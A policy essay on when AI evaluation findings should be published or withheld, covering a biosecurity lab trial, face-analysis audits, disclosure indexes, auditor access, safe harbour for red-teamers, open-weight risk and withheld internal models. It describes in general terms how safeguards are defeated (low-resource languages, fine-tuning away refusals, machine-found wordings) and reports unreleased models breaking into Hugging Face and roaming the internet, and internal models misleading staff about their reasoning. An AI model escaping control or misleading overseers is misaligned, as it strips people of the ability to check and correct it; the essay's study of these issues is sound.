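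The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

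So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

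The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, which made the work easier than it would be in practice. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. On the other hand, they were beginners and could not study outside their sessions. Trained biologists who lack one crucial technique are closer to the Goldilocks zone, but the trial did not test them.

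The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, more than a year ago. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but Hong and colleagues cite a newer biology system that makes far fewer such errors. Users may also have become better at getting help from models. SecureBio's test scores also suggest that current models could help more than the trial found, although the trial gives reason to be cautious about those scores, since models that did well on written tests gave beginners only modest help in the lab. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

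The trial gives overseers reason to doubt that every technical passage creates many new attackers. The evaluator in the earlier example used a written planning task, which could make the hazard look larger than a laboratory test would. But the trial can't show that publishing a laboratory remedy is safe, because a remedy for the step that defeats most beginners could matter far more than general help.

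Hong and colleagues published their study after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorized publication. The board included one representative each from two of the study's funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The paper gives the design, statistics and limits in enough detail for outsiders to criticize them. However, the study found a modest effect, which is easier to publish than an alarming one, and nobody knows what the board would have done if the models had tripled the success rate.

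### When is a claim of hazard justified?

Critics of secrecy object that almost any awkward fact can count as a hazard. Bostrom's list of information hazards partly supports them because it includes embarrassment hazards, where disclosure damages someone's reputation, and the risk of learning how a film ends. A company that failed a safety test could call the result an information hazard and be right under Bostrom's definition. Bostrom acknowledges that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and he quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that access to secrets is the chief source of power for many insiders.

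The inequality can be used to separate the two. An embarrassing fact that helps no attacker has an N of zero, so publishing it can't make an attack more likely, however much it harms the company. There may be other reasons to keep it private. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* outlines a later article in which Swire treats the wish to beat competitors as a separate motive from security. A company with a genuine trade secret should claim it as one.

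Embarrassment can occasionally affect the quality of a review too. Bostrom cites a study which found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. Evaluators may need to argue over a draft in private for the same reason, but that would not justify hiding their conclusions.

Someone who claims that a report poses a security hazard should be able to identify the passage, the step it would make easier, and the kind of person who could use it. They should also have searched the published literature and found that such a person could not easily get the information elsewhere. Researchers could get better evidence from a trial, by giving people with the right level of skill the report with or without the disputed passage and comparing how they do on a harmless substitute for the task. A trial would be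 slow and expensive, and it would expose more people to the passage, so independent specialists will usually have to judge the claim without one.

Expert judgement should be enough to withhold a short passage for a limited time, because proof that publishing it is dangerous might come only after the harm. Withholding a whole report, or keeping a passage secret indefinitely, needs stronger evidence and a review date. If the developer has fixed the flaw that let a dangerous prompt through, and the prompt also fails on other companies' models, the original reason for withholding it no longer applies.

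Headline findings are the hardest to justify withholding on the grounds that they could alert attackers. Companies, governments and evaluators have publicly discussed the possibility of using AI for biological weapons for years, so someone would have to show that attackers have still overlooked it. The case for withholding is stronger when the headline names a particular model and weakness, but the evaluator could leave out the weakness and still publish the result.

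## What is lost when findings are withheld from the public?

The inequality in the last section covers only attacks, so it leaves out much of what civil-rights groups and academic auditors hope to gain from publication. They argue that outsiders catch mistakes that a company and its chosen evaluators miss, and that naming companies publicly forces them to fix faults. They also argue that people need evidence to contest decisions that affect them, and that a company should not control what others know about its product. The evidence for these arguments comes mostly from products that discriminate, and some of the arguments apply better than others to a model that might help someone make a weapon.

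### What naming did to face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classify people as male or female from a photograph. It first examined two photograph collections that researchers used as benchmarks, and found that 79.6 per cent of the people in one and 86.2 per cent in the other had lighter skin. An average score on such a collection can hide a serious fault. If half of the darker-skinned people in the second collection were women, a system that misclassified a third of those women would lose only about 2.3 percentage points of overall accuracy.

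Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection and scored each group separately. The systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7 per cent, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

In December 2017, the auditors sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, a version of their paper that left out the company names. The version with names came out about seven weeks later. Security researchers report software flaws in much the same way, giving a private warning before they publish.

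*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions of their systems within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each system's error rates for the groups it misclassified most and least.

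| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how much they had improved. The named companies might also have made some of their repairs anyway. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, so it is hard to believe the timing was a coincidence.

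The follow-up also shows why outsiders want to see the methods as well as the headline result. IBM reported that its new system misclassified 3.46 per cent of darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only answers its system gave with more than 99 per cent confidence. A reader who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The companies fixed the problems the auditors had measured, but the auditors had tested only one task. A 2019 United States government study examined a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It found that some systems wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

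### Would naming work for weapons-related capabilities?

Evaluators can't publish a full test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but this need not stop them from publishing results. When the auditors of face-analysis software retested the companies, they had not yet given their test photographs to the public or to any company, although their paper explained how to build a similar collection. SecureBio already takes a comparable approach, publishing scores by name and keeping some of its questions private.

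The checks that ordinary readers could make are harder to replace. Anyone who doubted the face audit could open an account with one of the companies and test some photographs. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and it would be unsafe for most people to try it. A second evaluator would have to repeat the test in private, and the public would have to trust both evaluators.

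The commercial pressure is also different. Customers want face analysis that makes fewer errors, so a company with a bad score loses sales. A high score in virology may attract customers, since drug companies want models that are good at biology. Naming the most capable model could therefore advertise it.

To embarrass the right companies, a ranking would have to measure how much dangerous help each company's safeguards still let through to an ordinary user. It would also show attackers which company to try first. The notice period in the face audit suggests a partial solution. The evaluator could warn the companies privately and name them after they have made repairs or a deadline has passed. As with software flaws, this helps only if the companies can make the repairs in time.

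### What companies disclose now

A ranking of safeguards would need results that most companies don't publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition of the Stanford index that CDT cited, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. It covers the main model each company offered in May 2025. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before.

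The fall exaggerates how much more secretive the industry has become. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, some of the revised ones are stricter, and the mix of companies changed. Only 7 companies agreed to report on themselves, down from 14. Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy went into its model, but it stopped doing so in 2025.

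Disclosure is especially thin on the evidence that an overseer would need to check a company's claims about risk:

| What the company publishes | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| Enough code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Risk tests run before release, with results at release | 4 |
| Enough code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| The outside parties it contracts to assess risk | 5 |
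| How well its safeguards work | 3 |

On average, companies answered 40 per cent of the questions about capabilities and 32 per cent of those about risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks because good capability results help to sell a model, while admitting a risk may invite lawsuits.

But scores varied widely between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60 per cent on the questions about risks and only 25 per cent on those about capabilities, whereas companies overall scored higher on capabilities than on risks. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none of the questions about risks. Several companies publish much less than the leading American developers, though arguments about secrecy tend to concern what those developers leave out of their reports.

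Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security to justify their silence on other questions. Evidently both companies think they can describe their defences in general terms without helping a thief.

### Results before and after safeguards

A company that tests its safeguards has at least two results to report, and each is misleading by itself. Suppose that two models, with their filters and refusals switched on, each give useful answers to 5 per cent of an evaluator's dangerous questions. With the safeguards off, one answers 8 per cent and the other 80 per cent. The second model is far more capable of giving dangerous help and depends almost entirely on its safeguards to prevent it, but a public that saw only the 5 per cent figure would think the two models equally safe.

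The difference matters whenever the safeguards might fail. Someone may steal the weights, find a wording that gets past the refusals, or train the model further. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large language models by training them on a small number of harmful examples. The figure with safeguards off is the better guide to what would happen if the safeguards failed. But on its own it overstates what an ordinary customer can get today, so the public needs both figures.

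The main objection to publishing the two figures is that they also help adversaries, who can infer from a wide gap that a model is worth stealing, and from a narrow gap on a capable model that its safeguards are weak. A hostile state could probably use published scores in general biology to guess which models are worth stealing. The risk of exposing weak safeguards is a better reason to delay publication until the company has fixed them. Neither risk seems a good reason to withhold the figures permanently, since they contain no instructions and legislators can use them to see how much depends on a company's filters.

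### Why asking the model questions is too little

Both figures are only as reliable as the search that produced them. Many outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, which auditors call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too little.

An auditor can ask a model only a small fraction of the possible questions, so she has to guess which ones matter. A single harmful answer proves that a fault exists, but she can't rule one out however many harmless answers she gets. She also can't always tell whether the model declined to answer or a separate filter blocked its answer, so she doesn't know what protection would remain if the filter failed.

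An auditor with white-box access can examine a model's weights and internal calculations. She can work out how small changes to a question would alter the answer, and use this to find wordings that defeat the safeguards. Some of these wordings look like nonsense, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. She can also train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

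Outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, covers the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results. With these, an auditor knows where to look and can trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

To illustrate what an auditor gains by looking inside a model, Casper and colleagues describe one that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only ask questions can report that she saw no sign of this. If she can also look inside the model and finds nothing that distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, she has much stronger evidence that the model won't do it. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for looking inside a model are imperfect, and that the most thorough ones don't yet work on large models.

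Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Experience with attacks supports them, since researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model whose workings they could see.

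This is an argument for giving auditors deeper access, not for giving more people access. Giving everyone white-box access would mean publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues instead propose that auditors run their tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or work at the developer's offices under conditions similar to those of employees. They also want the public to know what access the auditors had. They warn that a shallow audit can do harm by leading people to trust a system on false grounds.

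An audit card, published with an evaluation, would give readers a short, standard record of who the evaluators were, what they set out to test and how, what access and time they had, who paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. A card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would have shown readers at the outset how little time two of the outside evaluators had. It would have helped readers decide how far to believe the results, though it would not have let them repeat the tests.

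### Testers whom nobody invited

Even a well-documented audit includes only the work of evaluators the company let in. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. These terms deter honest researchers as well as criminals, because researchers' tests can look exactly like misuse. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

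Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, companies would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's published rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, they would not suspend those researchers' accounts. Someone seeking a weapon could claim to be a researcher, so companies might let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts deserve protection, or else offer a transparent appeal to researchers who lose their accounts.

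The evidence that fear suppresses research comes largely from informal conversations among evaluators, who described colleagues choosing milder subjects or sharing sensitive findings only with friends. Studies that were never done can't be counted, but uninvited researchers have found many flaws in released models. They got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and removed safeguards through companies' paid customization services.

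A safe harbour can coexist with secrecy about hazardous detail, since the rules could require a researcher to report a dangerous wording privately and publish only a general account of it. Longpre and colleagues complain that researchers have no clear guidance on whether to publish such wordings, so some reveal too much and others too little.

In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed a coordinated way to report flaws in AI systems. Researchers would describe each flaw in a standard form, developers would run programmes to receive the reports, and a shared system would pass them to everyone the flaw might affect. Sharing the reports matters because an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. If a researcher warns only one company, the others remain exposed, but publishing the attack to warn them all also informs attackers.

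The 2025 index has seven criteria for what happens after release, including whether a company runs a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws), explains how outsiders can report flaws, and discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. IBM met all seven and OpenAI met five, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. Some companies' scores may make them look better than they are, because a company can meet the legal-action criterion with a policy that promises little.

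The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has since made preliminary recommendations on sharing information and reporting incidents, and wants such schemes to be "precisely scoped". These schemes may help its members warn one another sooner, but they don't protect an outside researcher who fears losing her account.

### Evidence for the people affected

Rejected job applicants, like those in the earlier example, need evidence to seek a remedy for themselves. Under European law, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, which may entitle them to a remedy. The company's own account may not be enough. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A language model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't match how it reached that decision.

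This argument is weaker for weapons-related findings. A pathogen threatens everyone, and there is no individual decision to appeal. The nearest equivalent is a lawsuit after an attack, in which victims would want to know what the developer had learned from its tests. A court could order the developer to hand over that evidence and could seal the hazardous parts. The victims' need is therefore a reason to preserve the full report, but not to publish all of it in advance.

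### When a company controls the evidence

The tobacco industry shows the harm that can result when a company chooses what others know. For about fifty years, tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm and made fraudulent claims about safety, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). Lawsuits eventually brought the information out, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the consequences for public health had by then been devastating.

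In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to identify four ways companies can manage evidence about risk. Concealment is one of them. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What the company controls | How an AI developer might do it |
|---|---|
| Which evidence exists | It never tests the model with the safeguards off |
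| Who sees the evidence | It gives the result to a few executives and no one else |
| Whether people believe the evidence | It funds friendly researchers to dispute an outside audit |
| Whether it admits the risk | It publishes the scores but avoids concluding that the model crossed a threshold |

A duty to publish results mainly affects who sees the evidence. It may even discourage companies from gathering evidence, since they would have to publish whatever they found. This is presumably why Ezell and Bucknall's list of policy options includes compulsory experiments and assessments by outsiders, as well as limits on confidentiality and protection for whistleblowers. They also list wider legal privileges, which would increase secrecy but could improve the evidence by letting a company examine its own risks candidly without handing the results to people who might sue it.

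Ezell and Bucknall argue from other industries, so they show only that AI developers have a motive for secrecy. Developers' incentives may not always favour secrecy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* contends that companies with sound safety practices would reduce their exposure to lawsuits by publishing those practices and having outsiders verify them.

### Openness without anyone to act on it

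Sceptics reply that publication changes little unless somebody understands the evidence and can make the company respond. For example, the transparency index has publicly ranked companies since 2023, yet between 2024 and 2025 Meta's score roughly halved and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. The index's new questions explain part of this, but the ranking did not produce the rapid repairs that followed the face audit.

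The most likely reason is that the face-analysis companies had an embarrassing fault they could fix within months, while few people stop using a chatbot because its maker won't describe its tests. The three top scorers on the index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it.

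Even the face audit had limited effects on its own. Civil-rights groups cited it in letters to companies and officials, but IBM, Microsoft and Amazon withdrew or paused sales of face recognition to the police only in June 2020, after mass protests. By then, several American states and cities had also begun to restrict the technology. The audit gave campaigners and lawmakers evidence, but their pressure was also needed to change who could buy the product.

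The sceptics are right that publication needs enforcement behind it. A regulator with expert staff could read a confidential report and order repairs, and for a biological finding that may be the quickest way to get them. But the public would still need to know the main finding and how the evaluators reached it. Otherwise it could not tell whether the regulator had ordered the repairs or done nothing.

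## Does the answer change when the thing withheld is the model itself?

An order to repair a model achieves little once a company has published the model's weights, because the company can then only offer a corrected version. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that the company can't make anyone install the new version, and that people who want to exploit the flaw have a good reason not to.

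Neither open weights nor a published report can be recalled, but open weights pose additional risks. A model may supply dangerous facts that an editor could remove from a report. People who have the weights can also train the model further, which may undo its refusals or add abilities it lacked when the developer tested it. They can do this on private machines, where the developer can't see them.

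The same freedom helps overseers. Anyone with the weights can look inside the model, as Casper and colleagues want auditors to, without asking permission or risking a suspended account. Other researchers can repeat the work years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. However, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) notes that most developers of open models don't publish the training data, which some audits also need.

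### Two early positions

Seger and colleagues, several of whom worked at GovAI, accepted that open publication had served ordinary software well because it helped defenders more than attackers. They expected it to help attackers more in the case of the most capable AI models, partly because, like Shevlane and Dafoe, they thought the models' flaws would be hard to fix. They argued that some future models would be too risky to release openly "at least initially", but might become safe to release once society was better prepared. They did not propose a general ban, and they did not think the models of 2023 were capable enough to cause the most extreme harms.

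Seger and colleagues also asked whether people could get the benefits of openness in other ways. Developers could give researchers and auditors the access their work requires, or release a model in stages. The public could have a democratic say in how companies develop and govern AI. They conceded that these alternatives have shortcomings. For an overseer, the most serious is that she would usually have to request access from the company she wants to check.

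A few months later, Kapoor and colleagues, a group that included staff of CDT, Hugging Face and Mozilla, took a more favourable view of open release. Their main objection was that research on the dangers had neglected marginal risk, meaning the harm that open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. If an open model will write a convincing scam email, for example, that shows little about the danger of open release when a closed model would write one too. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed work on seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly measured marginal risk.

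They proposed a test with six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes:

1. Specify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
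6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The two papers are easier to reconcile than the later quarrel suggests. Seger and colleagues were mostly predicting the risks of future models, while Kapoor and colleagues were judging the evidence on existing ones. They differ more on what to do while the evidence is poor. Seger and colleagues want the developer to assess the risks rigorously before releasing a highly capable model. Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk test tends in practice to leave that work to whoever says the model is dangerous.

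### The test applied to GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a good model to apply the test to because the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared it directly with closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

For the first step, suppose a criminal group with modest skills wants to break into the network of a medium-sized company. Without open models, the group could use ordinary hacking tools or pay for a closed model. The existing defences include the company's own security and the closed developer's ability to spot misuse and cut the group off, as Anthropic has done to a group backed by the Chinese state.

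The fourth step is to work out what GLM-5.2 adds. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

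GLM-5.2 thus gave the criminals little raw ability they couldn't already buy. But it was cheaper, at roughly $46 for a long run on the simulated network, compared with $85 for either Opus model. AISI also says safeguards did little to hinder its tests of recent open models. Most of the added risk comes from the missing controls, since nobody can ban the group from a model it runs itself.

As for the fifth step, a company that installs patches promptly and watches its network can probably cope. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model would do worse against such a company. One with old software and no security staff is in more trouble. Open models can also help the defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, whose safeguards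 couldn't tell that Hugging Face was defending itself. It then turned to GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", as its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, says in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a reprint of a CNBC report. (Jernite is also one of Kapoor's co-authors.)

The largest uncertainty is how many attackers the closed companies stop. GLM-5.2 added a good deal of risk if those companies catch most serious misuse, but very little if criminals easily evade their bans. AISI's tests can't resolve this, because they measure models and not how criminals behave. On present evidence, the marginal risk looks real but modest.

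The test can miss risk that builds up over several releases, a weakness this example hides. Suppose ten open models come out in turn, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points over the one before. Every release passes as a small addition, yet together they raise the chance by 30 points. An overseer can correct for this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date in the past. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out a related problem: a comparison on release day doesn't show what a model will do after users have trained it further. It proposes agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a new evaluation. It also says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available, a complaint Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024.

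### The letter of July 2026

By mid-2026, officials in Washington were considering whether to restrict Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy from that day lists 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla. By 3 August the list on Microsoft's website had more than 270. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

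The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can fail too, in ways outsiders can't detect. The point about undetected failures should appeal to any overseer. But most of the signatories are businesses, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's position tends to follow its income. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to models that only they hold. These financial motives don't make either side wrong, but they do make a long list of signatures weak evidence about safety.

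Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). He said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not protect anyone from attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

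He disagreed with the letter about who gains from broad access. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more, especially in biology, where a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence would take years even in the best case. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made much the same argument in its newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

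Amodei did not specify what should happen to an open model that fails the test. Scott Alexander pointed this out in Astral Codex Ten, adding that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers are barred from publishing the weights of models that fail, the test could amount to a ban on the strongest open models, though one based on evidence about each model.

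Developers might escape that choice by removing the dangerous knowledge before release. They could filter it out of the training data, an option discussed in the work on censoring chemical data. They could also use modular pretraining, which the software company AE Studio developed with Anthropic researchers and promotes as a way to make open models safer. Further training can undo a model's refusals, but it can expose much less if the model never learned the material.

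Filtering training data should work best for narrow subjects such as particular pathogens. It would be much harder for hacking, because attacking a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing or repairing one. Someone who already has the missing texts could also train the model on them, so filtering helps most against people who couldn't have found the information themselves. Overseers would also need to check what the developer removed and whether the model can still work it out.

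### What a few months' delay is worth

A company that withholds its weights because of a cyber capability may gain only months of protection. In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The gap between closed and open models is an average, and progress is uneven. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, open models would match them between August and November. AISI warns against treating its results as a prediction of this. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the next leading Chinese model, it still trailed the best American models by a wide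 margin, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

A few months is long enough for a bank to install a patch, but Amodei expects a defence against a virus to take years. The lag in biology may also differ, since AISI says its findings don't extend beyond cyber.

The delay only helps defenders who know about it. If a company keeps both its model and the headline finding secret, banks and hospitals won't spend those months preparing. The short lag is therefore a reason to publish headline findings early. It also suggests that some hazardous details should be withheld only temporarily. An overseer who agrees to withhold an attack technique because only one closed model can produce it should reconsider when an open model can do the same.

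Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag. Some open developers train their models on the answers of leading closed models. This technique, called distillation, requires access to the closed model.

Alexander would rather wait than restrict open weights now. He expects AI to make attacks slightly more deadly before it makes them vastly more deadly, and he thinks governments will act after the first small disaster. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He admits that such attacks are rare and AI is advancing quickly, so there may be no small disaster to serve as a warning. Another problem with waiting is that a ban after the disaster would stop new releases, but people would still have copies of the model that caused it.

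### Who gets a restricted model?

Between publishing the weights and keeping a model entirely private lies restricted release, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets only approved users send questions. Several companies used it in 2026:

| Model | First users | Stated purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | American government agencies and private companies that work with Anthropic | Finding and repairing security flaws |
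| GPT-Rosalind, for biology (April) | "Qualified customers" of OpenAI | Strict internal controls against misuse |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | A small group of OpenAI's trusted partners | The US government asked for a staggered release |
| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber features (September) | A small group of testers | OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk as critical |

The details of the first two come from an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which draws on a report in *TIME*. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the third. Axios reported the limits on Astra in September.

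These criteria suit an established company or agency. A large laboratory can show that it has strict internal controls, but a graduate student or a small civil-rights group probably can't. Steph Batalis, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told *TIME* that "legitimate" researchers are harder to define outside American institutions, which raises a question of fairness to scientists elsewhere. An academic who wants to check the developer's claims doesn't obviously qualify for either of the April programmes, because she isn't looking for security flaws in her own network or designing a drug.

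Some people frustrated by restrictions still support them. Under the older practice, chatbots refuse everyone's questions about, for example, mutations that help the COVID virus spread. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, called these refusals frustrating but correct. Restricted release eases the frustration for approved researchers, who can get answers that the public can't.

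Some unauthorized users reportedly got into Mythos Preview within weeks, despite the restrictions. In late May Anthropic said it had improved its safeguards and would soon offer models of similar cyber ability to all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The approved list was a temporary measure while the company built better filters. But filters also exclude people, as Hugging Face discovered in July, and a legitimate defender who is refused during an attack has little time to appeal.

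### Models that stay inside the company

An approved list at least lets some people outside the company use the model. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that many employees thought too powerful to release safely. It spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of the internal discussions. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says the debate extended to whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, which was to offer future models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

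Neither company has announced that it will withhold its whole next generation. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week before the Axios report. The Axios report also relies on unnamed sources. But if the companies do keep their strongest models internal, most of the ways outsiders check a model will stop working. Independent researchers can't test a model they can't access, even with a safe harbour. ARI's proposed duty to publish evaluation results would not cover these models either.

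Outsiders can still check some of what a withheld model produces. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to Exame, the communities around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer, say they have verified it. They didn't need access to the model, because the proof contains everything required to check it. But outsiders can't check a company's claim that the model is under control from the company's statement alone. Even the company's staff may struggle to confirm it, because some of the internal models reportedly gave misleading explanations of their own reasoning.

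Keeping a model internal doesn't protect the public from it. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased at the time, and the models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realized. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). In the same article, US congressman Greg Casar says the public should hear directly from the employees who raised the alarm. Unless a company invites in an evaluator such as METR, employees may be the only people who can contradict its account.

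### Power and time

People and groups with little else in common argue that restricting access to models concentrates power. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has published the weights of many models, has called it dangerous to treat an "extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, fears that a government that restricts open models could interfere with people's access to information. Kapoor and colleagues argue more specifically that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may say and do, even as people come to depend on such models for information and communication.

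For a capability such as hacking, the concern extends beyond corporate rules to who holds the capability. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, has reportedly used Mythos. Restricting the model kept it from many criminals, but it also gave a few companies and agencies an ability that other people lacked and couldn't examine. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects to companies choosing the users at all, which he compares to letting a company decide how much poison may go into drinking water. He wants the government to decide instead, but that would not reassure people who mainly fear the government.

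Supporters of restriction reply that it gives defenders time to prepare. This argument is strong for a limited release like the first months of Mythos Preview, when the approved users were finding and repairing flaws in software that many other people use. The argument is weaker for GPT-Rosalind, because it is less clear what harm an open release would have caused or what defenders could finish in the meantime. It hardly applies to a model kept inside the company, unless the company uses the model to strengthen other people's defences or at least tells them what to prepare for.

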